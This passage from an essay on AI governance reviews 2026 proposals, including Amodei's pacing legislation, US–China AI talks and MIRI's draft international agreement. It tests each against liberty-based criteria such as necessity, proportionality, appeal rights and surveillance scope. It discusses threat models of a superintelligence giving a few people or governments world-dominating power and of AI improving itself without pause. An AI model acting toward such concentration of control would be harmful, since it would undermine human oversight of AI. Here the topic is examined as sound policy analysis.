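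### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Such tools would make an agreement easier to enforce but would not by themselves give anyone the authority to use them.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of each company alone, but one that slows down may fall behind the others. If they all agreed to slow down together, they might be breaking laws against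 collusion.

Amodei answered part of this at the end of November with a plan for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.
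- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without pause. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
- The government could block training that was too risky.

The plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge is not absurd, because large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September essay on similar grounds, since Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. But Karpf concluded that the companies need more outside regulation, while Sacks's objection is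 an argument against it. A proposer's self-interest is a reason to demand good evidence, but under the presumption of liberty any proposed restriction needs good evidence anyway.

Other critics thought the plan too national. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States will probably need an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate a deal, possibly modelled on MIRI's draft. If China refused, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises this way of thinking as nationalism and calls for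 stronger international institutions.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the American and Chinese governments held a first formal dialogue on AI, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two leaders then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

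When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American officials said both leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision made with AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work, and Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement.

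Few of these proposals would create any authority above states:

| Proposal | Whom it could compel | Authority above states |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel | Nobody | None |
| US–China dialogue and safety channel | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's legislation | Companies subject to American law | None |
| Inspection agency on the nuclear model | States that have accepted inspections | Some, though a great power could defy it |
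| Joint AGI project with a monopoly | Anyone else who tried to build AGI | Yes, if states enforced the monopoly |
| MIRI's draft agreement | In practice, every state except the United States and China | Yes, but only over AI |

By December 2026 governments had adopted only the first two. The draft agreement would not create a full world government, because the United States and China could each veto its decisions and nobody could coerce either of them without risking a major war. The difference between the agreement and a world government would matter less to Brazil or Kenya, which on this one subject would have to obey rules that two foreign governments could change without their consent.

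### Testing the draft agreement, feature by feature

Under the argument from liberty, advocates of a new authority must show that it is necessary and that its powers are no wider than the danger requires. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies similar tests to a different case, rule by a superintelligent AI. Before anyone moves a power above the state, lower levels of government must have shown that they cannot do the job. The power must also be proportionate to the problem, and something must stop it from spreading.

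If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, they have a fairly good case that a halt of several decades would have to cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before somebody else did.

The draft's purpose is only to control superintelligence. People could train small models without permission, and most uses of AI would stay legal. But the powers it creates are broader than that purpose requires. The technical body could redefine which research is off limits, and in an emergency its director could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days. Anyone who trained a model above the limits without permission would be treated as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they intended. De Jasay would have objected that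 this makes people prove their innocence. A defender could answer that nobody can yet tell before training whether a large model will be dangerous.

The lack of an expiry date is a serious weakness from the standpoint of liberty, but an agreement that could lapse would not guarantee a long halt. If it lapsed every five years unless both governments renewed it, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of doing so each time, the chance of getting the three renewals needed to last twenty years would be about 26 percent. A compromise would keep the ban on superintelligence permanent but let the powers to monitor people lapse unless the members renewed them. The Chicago draft constitution treated emergencies similarly.

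The right to withdraw would protect a state very little. A state that left the organisation would lose its chips and could still be attacked if it did what the agreement prohibits. Scher and colleagues have a reason for these terms, since a superintelligence built by a former member would be as dangerous as any other. Even so, no country could offer refuge to people who wanted to do forbidden research, although they could still flee a government that mistreated them in other ways.

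The draft does best on enforcement. The technical body would have no army, and the United States and China would each check the other's conduct. To turn the agreement into a world tyranny, someone would have to control both governments or persuade them to cooperate. This preserves the rivalry on which premise 3 depends, but it protects those two governments better than it protects anyone else. They might agree to ignore each other's abuses, or use the agreement to keep other countries weak. By Mill's standard the draft would need the strictest proof, because the permanent vetoes would make its rules very unequal.

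Nobody outside the Council could appeal to an independent judge. Researchers could ask the technical body to reconsider a rule, and a state could complain to the Council about a military strike. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself. National courts might help in some countries, but even American judges have left open whether freedom of speech protects information that the law treats as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons this way since 1946. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A world court with power over the technical body would improve the draft, but only if the United States and China obeyed the court.

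The draft would involve much less surveillance than Bostrom's Panopticon. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, fewer than one in a million of the world's people. A researcher's own government could sit in on interviews, and people who exposed violations could claim asylum in other member states, which is possible only because separate states would still exist. But the draft sets no limit on how many people the inspectors may watch, so monitoring could extend to the about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or to the tens of millions who may know the basics. A numerical limit, or a rule that inspectors need specific grounds to monitor someone, would answer much of this objection.

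### Powers that grow, and a race that someone wins

Ilya Somin's point that central power tends to grow in federations would apply here too. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves and bind every other member. They could add new subjects, such as biotechnology, for good reasons or bad ones.

Technical progress might also lower the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the ban on research failed and this trend continued, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three to keep the same margin of safety. Inspectors would then have to find single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible,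 so they want to restrict research instead.

The draft may already be out of date in another respect. It would control how people train AI models but mostly not how they use existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, and warned that controls on the use of AI would be more invasive. By mid-2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. So an agreement signed now might have to require monitoring of what people ask AI to do, which would affect far more than 5,000 researchers.

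History gives some reason to doubt that such powers always grow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban their medium-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Western countries set up a committee after the Second World War to keep advanced technology from communist states, and closed it in 1994. American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon for decades, until the government relaxed the rule in the 1990s. The IAEA has gained stronger inspection rights since 1957 but still deals only with nuclear matters. Arms-control bodies have more often collapsed or stayed weak than turned into governments. But none of them controlled a technology as useful for ruling people as AI.

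The main reply to these worries is that doing nothing may also end in a world government. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think the present race carries a far greater risk of tyranny. If a company learned to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* presents this as a crisis for people who trust free markets. These people oppose regulation because it might lead to tyranny, but some leaders of the industry they defend believe they are building a singleton.

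Ball answered that he thinks a singleton is unlikely and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody predicted and turned out well in the end. If Ball is right, the race is less dangerous and the agreement is harder to justify. Forethought expects that technology will normally spread, which gives his view some support. But the Industrial Revolution also helped a few European states conquer much of the world, so the precedent is not very reassuring for people who fall behind.

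The presumption of liberty counts against a company that could force its will on everyone just as it counts against a treaty. But the treaty would restrict people at once, while the AI race might never give anyone that power. De Jasay would still ask for evidence against each project, and Feinberg would ask whether milder rules, such as Amodei's, would work just as well.

A halt would also postpone the question of who controls superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had years of success making AI safe and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution. The governments that had enforced the halt would probably have the most influence over that project. Unless they had agreed in advance to share or give up control, they could become the rulers the halt was supposed to prevent.
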